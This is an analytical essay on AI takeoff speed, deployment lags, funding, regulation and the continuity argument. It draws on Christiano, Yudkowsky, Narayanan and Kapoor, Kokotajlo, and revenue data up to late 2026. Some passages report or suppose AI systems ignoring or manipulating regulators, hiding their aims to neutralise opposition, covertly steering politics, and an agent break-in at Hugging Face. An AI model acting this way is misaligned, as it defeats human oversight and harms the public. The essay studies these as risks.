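Deployment friction includes developers withholding capable models they do not trust. Experience and better tools usually reduce other kinds of friction, but this distrust may grow as models improve, because a more capable model can do more harm and is better at deceiving its testers. If methods of control do not keep up, developers could release a smaller share of what they can build each year. Employees at both companies are already debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

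A model that customers cannot buy can still write code and design experiments for its maker. Withholding it therefore slows the rest of the economy without necessarily slowing AI research. It may even help research a little, because chips that would have served customers can run experiments instead.

But the same safety concerns can restrict internal use and slow the next model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

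A model that a company keeps internal can still affect the outside world. Unreleased models carried out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some people in the industry also want companies to keep their strongest models internal and sell what those models produce, for example in science and mathematics. The outside world could then be affected by intermediate AI that it never uses directly, which would support the continuity argument. How well prepared the world would be for the next model depends on how much the companies disclose.

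### Paying for the next model

Outside frictions could still slow AI development by reducing its funding. Companies train models with revenue from customers and capital from investors who expect more revenue later. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes this as a flywheel, in which revenue buys computing power, which is used to make better models to sell. If hospitals, banks and ministries bought little, the flywheel would slow.

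Slow adoption had not stopped Anthropic from growing quickly by late 2026. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's account of its securities filing in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Over roughly the same period, the share of American businesses using AI rose by only about two fifths. An AI company can evidently grow very fast by selling much more to customers who already use AI, even if most firms are slow to adopt it.

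Anthropic is counting on much more growth, however. It disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $68 billion a year. It also made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Revenue grew about 47% over the previous quarter, down from about 144% the quarter before. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year, but if growth kept slowing at that rate, the company would soon have to raise more capital or cut its plans.

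Investors can cover such a shortfall for years if they believe the revenue will come, but they can also change their minds within weeks, as telecommunications companies found in 2001. Slow adoption is therefore more likely to cause a sudden halt in spending than a gentle slowdown. A halt would hurt Google less than Anthropic and OpenAI, because Google can pay for research out of its advertising business, while the other two depend much more on selling AI and raising capital. Fewer developers might survive, and the continuity argument depends on the leader having close rivals.

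### Chips, electricity and permits

Governments can slow AI development directly by controlling the supply of chips. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries to avoid importing them. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to these rented chips.

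This is the clearest example of an outside obstacle slowing AI development about as much as such obstacles slow AI use. But it applies only to developers in China. If it works, it will slow their progress and widen the American lead, which will make it harder to defend the last step of the continuity argument, in which rivals stay close.

Delays in getting electricity and building permits affect American developers too. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projects that they will use about 945 by 2030. The grid expands slowly. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024) found that the typical American power plant completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation, up from less than two in 2008. Anthropic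 lists chip production and grid expansion among the things that could stall AI progress, though it thinks a stall is unlikely.

Developers with enough money can avoid some of these delays. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI built a large data centre in Memphis in 122 days and ran it partly on gas turbines at the site. The county did not grant an air permit for the turbines until July 2025, after months of protest from residents. A training run, unlike a taxi ride or a hospital visit, can also take place wherever there is power, so developers need only one helpful state or country.

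If AI can halve the computing time an experiment needs, developers can also run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Jaffe and Sherburn's result suggests that this is possible for small experiments. The final training run of a large model would still need as much computing, unless the experiments led to a more efficient way to train. Power and chips therefore look like real bottlenecks on development, but developers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to relieve them, far more than anyone is spending to speed up the approval of AI in hospitals.

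### Laws that inform and proposals that delay

American state laws for the largest AI developers mostly require them to disclose what they are doing. METR publishes a guide to these laws for laboratory staff. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that two of the laws take effect at the start of 2027.

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
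| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

None of these duties requires a developer to wait for approval before it trains a model or uses one in research. California's law does address internal use, but it only requires large developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. Such laws could support the continuity argument in a different way, by giving outsiders information about systems they can't yet use.

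Companies also set limits for themselves, and these depend on measurements that are hard to make. In the public version of its Risk Report, Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

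Two recent proposals would go further and delay development itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. As Kaplan (2026) describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in relying on loss. A laboratory that had reached the limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, whose effects pretraining loss does not measure. It could also use the time to find better training methods, then move faster once allowed to continue.

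Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would let the government block risky training and would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. AI companies now face almost no delay at that step. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan may never become law, since David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

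Even if it did, the wait would delay progress by less than its full length, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make research r times as fast, a wait of w days sets progress back by w(1 − 1/r) days. For a model that makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 90-day wait sets progress back by 30 days. If a new generation would otherwise arrive every six months and each had to wait that long, progress would slow by about a seventh.

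## Would better AI shorten the delays before superintelligence arrives?

The friction reply works only if the obstacles stop intermediate AI but not superintelligence. If they hold back both, the world stays ordinary for a long time, but no sudden change follows. If they hold back neither, economies and armed forces change early, in line with the continuity argument.

Superintelligence could get past a regulator by persuading officials or by ignoring them. Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, imagines a well-behaved superhuman AI that honestly convinces regulators to let it cure diseases. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to ignore regulators. A superintelligence that obeyed the law but failed to persuade officials would have to wait for its permits.

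Whether friction holds back an AI system depends partly on whether the system obeys people. Davidson expected AI's effects to lag behind its abilities if it does what its makers intend. If it does not, he expected its effects to grow faster than its abilities, because the effects could jump when the AI stopped accepting human decisions about its use.

### A threshold or a gradual decline

In the 2021 transcript "Yudkowsky and Christiano", Yudkowsky expected AI to change little until it crosses a "threshold to bypass bureaucracy". Below that threshold, an AI could not put even a true self-driving car on the road unless it could manipulate the officials who approve cars. He thought that changing the world quickly against official resistance would take so much ability that the same system could run out of control if its makers had failed to align it. On this view, there is no period in which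 AI transforms the economy without also being capable of catastrophe.

He did describe one exception, which he presented as science fiction. A developer might use a fairly crude language model on Twitter to persuade voters and politicians to accept open borders and new housing, which would double world output in four years. He added that everyone would still die afterwards. But in this scenario, AI becomes persuasive enough to remove barriers years before it becomes dangerous in other ways.

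Christiano expected deployment to get faster gradually as AI improves, with no single threshold. *Yudkowsky and Christiano* quotes him as saying that current AI is slow to deploy, powerful AI will be fast to deploy, and the systems in between will fall in between. He gave no figures for these lags. The claim fits his general view that an earlier system could do whatever the final system can do, but more slowly. He said that if the last system can improve itself explosively in a day, a system years earlier could have done it in a month. By the same reasoning, an AI that overcomes every obstacle in a week should have a predecessor that overcame most of them in a year.

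One of his arguments depends on very short delays. He wrote that if someone can raise money to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train an AI that would radically transform the world, because the owner would get six months of absurd profits. A product that takes two years to approve and install would not earn those profits. Yudkowsky granted only that a lightly regulated product such as translation might make a lot of money in that time.

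The history of Uber supports Christiano's view that there is no single threshold. Uber entered New York in 2011 with an app, lawyers and lobbyists, and no superhuman abilities. By 2017 it provided more daily trips than the city's yellow taxis. A determined company could partly get around regulators, but it took six years, longer than many estimates of takeoff.

### Limits at every level

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the delays to last no matter how capable AI becomes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its transformative effects to take decades. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay, describes the four stages in their account.

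1. Invention: researchers find new methods, such as a better way to train models.
2. Innovation: developers turn the methods into products.
3. Adoption: people and firms choose the products and learn to use them.
4. Diffusion: organisations, laws and customs change to suit them.

Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, use software as an example. The language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and the last stage might bring software tailored to each person.

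Each stage can move only so fast, and the early stages also depend on the later ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero took about three hours to become better at chess than any human, because it could learn by playing against itself. Waymo's cars had to learn on real roads, which took over two decades by Narayanan and Kapoor's count. They expect most valuable work to resemble driving, because developers will find out what is wrong with a system only when people use it. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

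This account implies that a lot of AI must come into use before anyone can build the most powerful kind. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, says Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "ladder of generality", which society climbs through slow and messy advances that nobody can speed up just by buying more chips. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is possible in the usual sense. They argue that on many important tasks, such as forecasting elections, trained people are already close to the best possible performance because the outcome depends so much on chance.

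Their view therefore supports only part of the friction reply. They agree that intermediate AI will change the world slowly, but they deny that superintelligence will then arrive suddenly and escape the same limits. They also keep the continuity argument's order of events, in which intermediate AI transforms the world before anything much stronger exists, but they expect that transformation to take decades.

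Narayanan and Kapoor warn in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that people who mix their view with the opposite one risk "an internally inconsistent hodgepodge". But they also write that their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, so a reader can coherently accept one set without the other. Someone who expects superintelligence to end slow adoption suddenly can use their evidence on adoption, but has to argue separately that superintelligence is possible and would escape the limits they describe.

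### Their critics and their restatement

Critics dispute both parts of the account. *Lab vs. Life* suggests, as Besiroglu does, that AI could adapt itself to the job. It also suggests that early adopters, such as new companies and lightly regulated countries, could outcompete the cautious. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, thinks the main question is whether AI will improve itself. If it can do so inside a laboratory, slow adoption elsewhere will not hold it back.

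*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts much of what they say about adoption and grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It objects that slow adoption reveals something about institutions and very little about the technology. It also disputes that people will stay useful as supervisors. From 1998 the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov argued that a human and a computer together would beat a computer alone, but by about 2013 the human added nothing. In protein structure prediction, human methods had stalled at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%, so people had been far from the best possible result.

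In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor repeated their view that AI's effects would be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They wrote that neither disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 nor a new breakthrough should therefore change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. They also argued that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are mostly outside the system, and a better technical design cannot remove them. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

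They also reported that nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, less than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in about two months but took about another year to gain the next 100 million.

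Two of these figures changed quickly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that within days of GPT-5 starting to choose the reasoning model automatically, the share of free users who used reasoning models daily rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of subscribers rose from 7% to 24%. This change to the product removed a delay that had seemed to come from users' habits. ChatGPT grew from 200 million weekly users in August 2024 to 800 million in October 2025. Neither figure measures how much work people handed over, which Narayanan and Kapoor rightly consider more important.

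Events up to late 2026 fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption better than their account of invention. Models became much more capable while executives still used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, so invention could advance before institutions such as hospitals and ministries adopted AI. Programmers' use of AI did help invention, so the feedback Narayanan and Kapoor describe existed, but much of it came from one fast-moving industry. They wrote in 2025 that AI researchers were nowhere close to self-improving AI. A year later, METR's team tentatively credited AI with most of a doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself.

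### How better AI could speed up its own adoption

Better AI could shorten the delays most simply by fitting into work as people already organise it. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, points out that the need for specialists, data and training for each use limited the spread of earlier machine learning. A person can instruct a language model in ordinary words. If later models also open the right files, follow a firm's usual format and notice missing information, the firm will have less to redesign before it can start using them.

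Quick adoption of this kind may bring only the smaller gains. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) predicts far larger gains when people design whole processes around AI, such as a market where everyone's personal agent searches and negotiates for them. A shop can add a chatbot to its website in a week, but buyers, sellers and payment companies would all have to change together to create that kind of market.

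An AI could also learn on the job. Carnegie Endowment researchers list brittleness, unusual cases and a limited ability to learn from the task at hand among the reasons some experts expect reliable automation to take more than ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that much of what an organisation knows is not written down. New employees pick it up over months by asking questions and making mistakes, and a firm would have to prepare much less for an AI that could do the same.

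An AI that learns on the job would also have an advantage over people, because a company can copy it. Suppose an AI takes six months to learn how an insurer handles claims. The insurer can then run a thousand trained copies, whereas a thousand new employees would each have to learn the job. The next insurer would still have to train its own AI, since the first has no reason to share what its AI knows.

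AI agents might also do their own integration by writing the software that connects a firm's old systems. In 2025 people still did much of this work. OpenAI, for example, sent engineers to help the tractor maker John Deere and individual farmers use its models for advice on pesticides. An agent could write the connecting software in hours, but someone at the firm would still have to decide what the agent may see and change.

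Software firms offer the best evidence on how far agents remove delays, because they adopted agents early and face few legal barriers. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms. They compared changes at firms that had just adopted AI with changes at firms that had not yet adopted it. Coding assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but output rose less than coding productivity. With agents, the delay moved to code review. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of code changes.

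Better models could relieve that bottleneck if they made fewer mistakes, since reviewers would then have less to correct. Models that only write faster would make it worse. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas is optimistic that reorganisation, training and better tools will reveal the gains fairly soon. But Central Banking reported that the economists who spoke to the chair of the Federal Reserve in November 2026 thought firms, rather than the technology, set the pace of adoption.

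AI developers adopt much faster. Goryachev summarises research at OpenAI by the management scholar Ethan Mollick, which found that a quarter of staff ran four or more agents a week and that use had spread evenly across engineering, legal and personnel departments. Lawyers and personnel staff can evidently adopt agents quickly in the right setting. But OpenAI makes the agents and hires people who want to use them, and Mollick warns that the result may not apply to ordinary firms.

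Finally, new firms could replace slow ones because they have no old procedures to give up, but replacement takes time. Suppose new firms start with 1% of a market, and the ratio of their sales to the old firms' sales doubles every year. They would reach half the market after about 6.6 years, or 3.3 years if the ratio quadrupled every year. In medicine or law, new firms also need the same licences as old ones, so competition would not remove delays caused by legal requirements.

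The average lag might not fall even if all four of these ways work. Better models spread faster in existing uses, but they also make riskier uses possible. A firm may adopt a better email assistant in a week, while a model that can plan surgery has to go through years of trials. A fair test would follow one task over several generations of models, for example by measuring how long accountants take to adopt each one for the same kind of tax return.

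### Acemoglu's doubts

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), doubts that agents will soon spread this way. In August he said that AI still needs "a lot of detailed babysitting" and that there was little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding (Fortune, 2026). He noted that employment in customer service had barely changed in recent years. This is indirect evidence of slow adoption, because a firm can use AI to answer more questions without dismissing anyone. In an interview quoted by MIT, he also called it "a losing proposition" to market agents as replacements for people.

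Acemoglu set out the longer argument in an essay of July 2026. Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), a Chinese translation published in October, gives his forecast that AI will be able to take over less than 5% of work completely in the next ten years. His example is Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that reached 95% accuracy in 1997. He says consumers gained almost nothing from speech recognition for the next two decades because of a corporate takeover, poor marketing and incompatible software. But at 95% accuracy, a 300-word letter contains about 15 wrong words, which gave many people a good reason to keep typing. The software's limited accuracy therefore probably explains part of the delay.

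*The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) reprints questions about AI that Acemoglu posted on Twitter in early October, along with the economist Joshua Gans's answers. Acemoglu suspects that AI companies are producing "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence, and he compares it to a house of cards that is more likely to collapse as people demand more of it. After agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Gans says, Acemoglu wanted to confine AI to safe uses and treat it more like a laboratory pathogen than an everyday tool. Gans replies that this would stop people from experimenting and leave the technology to a few. He thinks society can learn to manage AI's faults after they appear, as it does with people's.

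If Acemoglu is right about the technology, the lag could grow as AI improves, since each advance would bring new failures and new demands for restrictions. This would help the friction reply if the restrictions covered hospitals and banks but not research inside AI companies, because intermediate AI would stay out of the economy while developers continued to use it. If the restrictions covered that research too, they would also delay superintelligence.

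### A worked example of lag and takeoff

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that in year 0 a new AI system takes 8 years to come into wide use, and that superintelligence arrives in year 5. If the lag for new systems halves every h years, a system released in year t comes into wide use in year

t + 8 × 2^(−t/h).

With h = 1, a system released in year 1 has a lag of 4 years and reaches wide use in year 5, just as superintelligence arrives. A system released in year 2 has a lag of 2 years and reaches wide use in year 4. All systems released between year 1 and about year 4.7 are in wide use by the time superintelligence arrives, whereas with h = 3 none of them are.

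| Lag for new systems halves every | First date on which any system is in wide use | Releases in wide use by year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Year 3.9 | Year 1 to about year 4.7 |
| 1.5 years | Year 5.0 | Only those from about year 2.8 |
| 2 years | Year 5.8 | None |
| 3 years | Year 7.0 | None |
| Never | Year 8.0 | None |

Even in the best of these cases, no system released from year 0 onwards is in wide use until late in year 3. Several generations then come into wide use almost together, because later systems overtake earlier ones that are not yet widely used. Companies and governments would have about 13 months of widespread AI before superintelligence. This fits Christiano's claim that lags shrink step by step, but living through it might feel much more like what Yudkowsky predicts.

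Faster AI progress leaves less time between wide use and superintelligence, even if the lag depends on how good AI is rather than on the date. Suppose progress in the first case is twice as fast, so that the lag halves every six months and superintelligence arrives after two and a half years, but the initial lag is still 8 years. The first system to come into wide use then does so only about two weeks before superintelligence.

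Davidson also points out that if AI goes from doing a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them in a few years, businesses will not have time to reorganise around systems that can do only part of a job. Those systems will then be of little use, and the first AI that many firms find worth adopting may be one that can do nearly the whole job.

### How long takeoff might last

Published estimates range from hours to decades, partly because forecasters measure between different start and end points. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought AI might go from mediocre to great at improving itself in a month or even an hour. Christiano expected that once AI's output matched that of humans, AI would take about a year to become twice as useful and then improve faster. In his example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so all the doublings after the first would fit into another year, though in practice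 some bottleneck would intervene.

Davidson's 2023 model is now mainly of historical interest. Allowing for jumps as well as smooth progress, he estimated a 25% chance that takeoff would last under a year and an 80% chance that it would last under ten years, assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100. These figures rested on a very high estimate of the computing power needed, and he thought such AI was unlikely before 2030. With a much lower estimate, the chance of a takeoff under a year rose to 40%.

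Newer estimates focus on AI research. The forecast published with *AI 2027* in 2025 gave a median of about one year from an AI that outperforms the best programmers to superintelligence, with wide margins of error. The same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how fast AI would progress once it had fully automated the software side of AI research. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress at the recent pace would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

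| Estimate | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | AI is mediocre at improving itself | AI is great at it | An hour to a month |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do all of them | Median 3 years |
| *AI 2027* forecast, 2025 | AI outperforms the best programmers | Superintelligence | Median about 1 year |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Present AI | Transformed economy and society | Decades |

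The last row measures AI's effects, while the others measure its abilities. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate capability, deployment and social transformation for this reason in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median forecasts were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They say the later date also requires deployment, which would imply a 69-year deployment lag. But the survey told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption" in both questions, so the gap is poor evidence about deployment. It probably reflects differences in how people answer questions about tasks and about occupations.

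If the lag in the worked example halved every year, a one-year takeoff would leave no time for anything released during it to spread. A four-year takeoff would leave about a month, and a ten-year takeoff would leave about six years. On Davidson's figures too, much of the economy would still be adopting AI when superintelligence arrived.

Even if takeoff is short, AI could bring change before it begins, because firms can adopt weaker systems. If takeoff lasts only a year, the most important factor is how widely people already use AI at the start.

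## Does the continuity argument need a transformed economy?

The continuity argument concludes that no single actor will suddenly gain a large lead while the world is unprepared. That conclusion is not about economic growth. Christiano measured takeoff by world output because he expected output to rise along with AI's other effects, so flat growth is evidence against his argument only if the two do move together.

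### Four ways the world could change

Before superintelligence exists, intermediate AI could speed up growth, strengthen armed forces, give the leading developer close rivals, or alarm governments and the public. Any of these could happen without the others.

Faster growth would do little by itself to prevent a decisive strategic advantage, since one company might run all the AI driving that growth. Growth matters mainly because it pays for rivals' AI and because politicians cannot overlook it.

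Stronger armed forces protect only the countries that have them. If AI improves many states' forces at about the same rate, an attacker gains little, but if it improves only the forces of the country with the best AI, that country can more easily gain a decisive advantage.

Close rivals rule out a sudden lead even without a transformed economy. If three companies in two countries have nearly equal AI while the world economy still grows at 3% a year, none of them can count on overpowering the other two. But rivals alone don't prepare the world for superintelligence, since all three might lose control of similar systems in the same month.

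A government can restrain a leading developer that has no close rival if it knows what the developer has built and has the power to stop the developer. The continuity argument therefore needs either close rivals or governments able to act, and it is strongest with both. The argument needs economic growth only if neither condition can be met without it.

### Output as a late signal

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that world output is a poor measure of takeoff. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. This point could come well before any visible catastrophe, perhaps on the day a developer finishes training the system that later causes the catastrophe.

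Faster growth and the point of no return each depend on certain AI capabilities and follow them after a delay. Suppose AI able to speed up growth appears in year 2 and takes five years to spread, while AI able to defeat its opponents appears in year 4 and takes one year to do so. The point of no return then comes in year 5 and growth picks up in year 7, even though the AI that speeds up growth appeared first. Kokotajlo thinks anyone who expects the two to coincide has to show that the capabilities are closely related and the delays are similar.

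Kokotajlo argues that growth could easily come later, though not that it must, and he gives several reasons. Speeding up the whole economy means automating many jobs, which requires AI that costs less than the people who do them. But a single AI that guides a political faction behind the scenes could cost a million dollars a day and still be worth running. New factories and robots take years to design, test and build, while wars and political struggles are sometimes over sooner. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI off the market.

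There are many more ways to make money with AI than to take over the world, so one might still expect some acceleration before any takeover. Kokotajlo replies that a visible acceleration might require automating 30% of human tasks, and he finds it plausible that by then AI could also do everything needed for at least one route to disaster. The 30% is only a supposition, but it is fairly close to the 38% of work that machines would have to take over to double output in the labour-only economy with σ = 0.3.

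Davidson accepts much of this. In his longer *Takeoff speeds report*, he calls economic measures lagging indicators that may not move until long after dangerous capabilities exist. He keeps output as a measure because it correlates with military power, technological progress and the total capacity to produce.

He also restates Christiano's definition in terms of the ratios between successive doubling times. If output's doubling time falls from 24 years to 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. The doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios of 2 to 3. Christiano's best guess for AI was about 2, while Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 and thought there was more than a 20% chance of one above 8. With a ratio of 8, an economy that had last doubled in 24 years would next double in 3, with no stage in between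 to serve as a warning.

Kokotajlo considers the market value of leading AI companies a significantly better measure than output. Investors can respond to effects that have not happened yet, but they also respond to much else, so market value can fall even when AI has not become less powerful. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 8% on 4 December, after a Senate hearing with its chief executive and a newspaper story about slow growth at OpenAI.

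### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo's historical case is the European conquest of much of the world. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and held ports along the coasts of Africa and Asia. He thinks other peoples had passed a point of no return by then, because they could do little to reverse European dominance. But the Industrial Revolution is usually dated to 1760, and world growth did not pick up much until around 1850.

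A reader of the forum version, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, commented that growth was already extraordinary by 1700. The reader measured growth by population, a rough stand-in for output when most people lived near subsistence.

| Period | Annual population growth, Britain | Annual population growth, world |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.18% |
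| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.41% |

Even 0.14% a year was fast by earlier standards. Had the world's population grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have multiplied about 4,000-fold. Common estimates are nearer 50-fold. On this reading, conquest and accelerating growth happened together, but an observer would have recognised the growth later. The reader compared this to an American economy that doubles in 15 years and then again in seven, with economists sure of a new era only at the end. Kokotajlo conceded that the case supported him less than he had thought.

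Technology also explains only part of the conquest. Hernán Cortés took Mexico in two years, but he had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of his opponents. Still, the conquest shows that a few states can gain enormous power by regularly using ships and guns, long before their economies grow at close to modern rates.

### An alarmed world with flat output

Kokotajlo also imagines a future in which deployment is slow but everyone is alarmed about AI. Several years pass between the first demonstration of a technology and the point when it is used widely enough to affect world output. A dangerous AI that hides its aims needs much less time, because it only has to neutralise its opposition. The point of no return therefore comes before growth speeds up. By then, weaker AI has become extremely profitable, smaller failures have given warning, and many actors have strong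 AI. Growth later jumps from 3% a year to 300%, with no period of 30% growth in between.

That is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, because no four-year doubling comes first. Kokotajlo calls it slow because he would judge takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether people have seen smaller failures, whether they are worried, and whether many projects have advanced AI.

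In this scenario, the friction reply is right about the economy, and no single actor has a sudden lead. The outcome is still a disaster, because the dangerous AI defeats alarmed people and close rivals. The continuity argument can be right about how power is distributed, but that doesn't imply that anyone is safe.

Kokotajlo reported after a conversation that Christiano was not persuaded and still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. One reason was that he thought AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so firms could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. By late 2026 developers were releasing better models every few months, but few of their customers had reorganised around any of them.

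### Christiano's revenue test

In a 2023 online discussion, Christiano proposed a test that can give results long before growth changes. He said that before growth becomes explosive, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year if takeoff is slow and less if it is fast, though nobody can say how much less. He supposed a believer in fast takeoff might spread their guess evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10 million a year (roughly ten people in a basement) to $10 trillion.

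That range covers six tenfold increases, each with a sixth of the probability. When yearly revenue reaches R dollars without a takeoff, the share of the range it has used up is

s = (log₁₀ R − 7) / 6.

Revenue of $1 billion is a third of the way through the range, and $100 billion is two thirds of the way. Revenue was certain to get that far under slow takeoff, but the probability was only 1 − s under fast takeoff, where s is the share of the range covered. Reaching that revenue therefore multiplies the odds in favour of slow takeoff by 1/(1 − s), which is 1.5 at $1 billion and 3 at $100 billion.

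Christiano guessed that revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023 and reach $10 billion in two or three years, if not sooner. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) gives the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI companies* defines annualised revenue as a company's recent revenue, such as last month's, extrapolated over a year.

| Date | Combined annualised revenue | Share of range used up | Odds of slow takeoff multiplied by |
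|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | 39% | 1.6 |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 47% | 1.9 |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 58% | 2.4 |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 67% | 3.0 |

Quarterly figures give the same result. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI told investors that its revenue for the quarter was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. At an annual rate, the two total $108 billion, which again covers 67% of the range. This total leaves out Google and every other developer, but because the scale is logarithmic, another $100 billion would raise the share only to 72%.

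Someone who gave slow takeoff a one-in-four chance before the test should now give it about even odds. That is a considerable change, but $108 billion is only about 0.1% of world output. Reaching $10 trillion would take another 93-fold increase. Epoch AI calculates yearly growth of 3.1-fold for 2024, 4.7-fold for 2025 and 7.5-fold for 2026, and at those rates the increase would take 4.0, 2.9 or 2.2 years respectively. Customers would then be spending close to a tenth of present world output on AI, which is hard to imagine without the wide deployment that people who make the friction reply doubt.

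Revenue growth may already be slowing. Forlini reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had expected. These figures come from anonymous sources, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculates them. Revenue also misses some of the growth in use because prices are falling. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

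Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, rejected the test. He said his view made no prediction about the revenue of today's AI because he didn't think such systems were early versions of the kind that would take off. He compared this to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium. He wrote that nobody would take this to mean that, under the law, every half-life from a femtosecond to the age of the universe is equally likely.

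Christiano answered that a claim about takeoff speed is also a claim about what happens beforehand. If today's kind of AI transforms the world first, takeoff is slow, whatever comes later. Byrnes must therefore expect revenue from that AI to level off, and Christiano asked on what principle it could reach $1 trillion but not $10 trillion.

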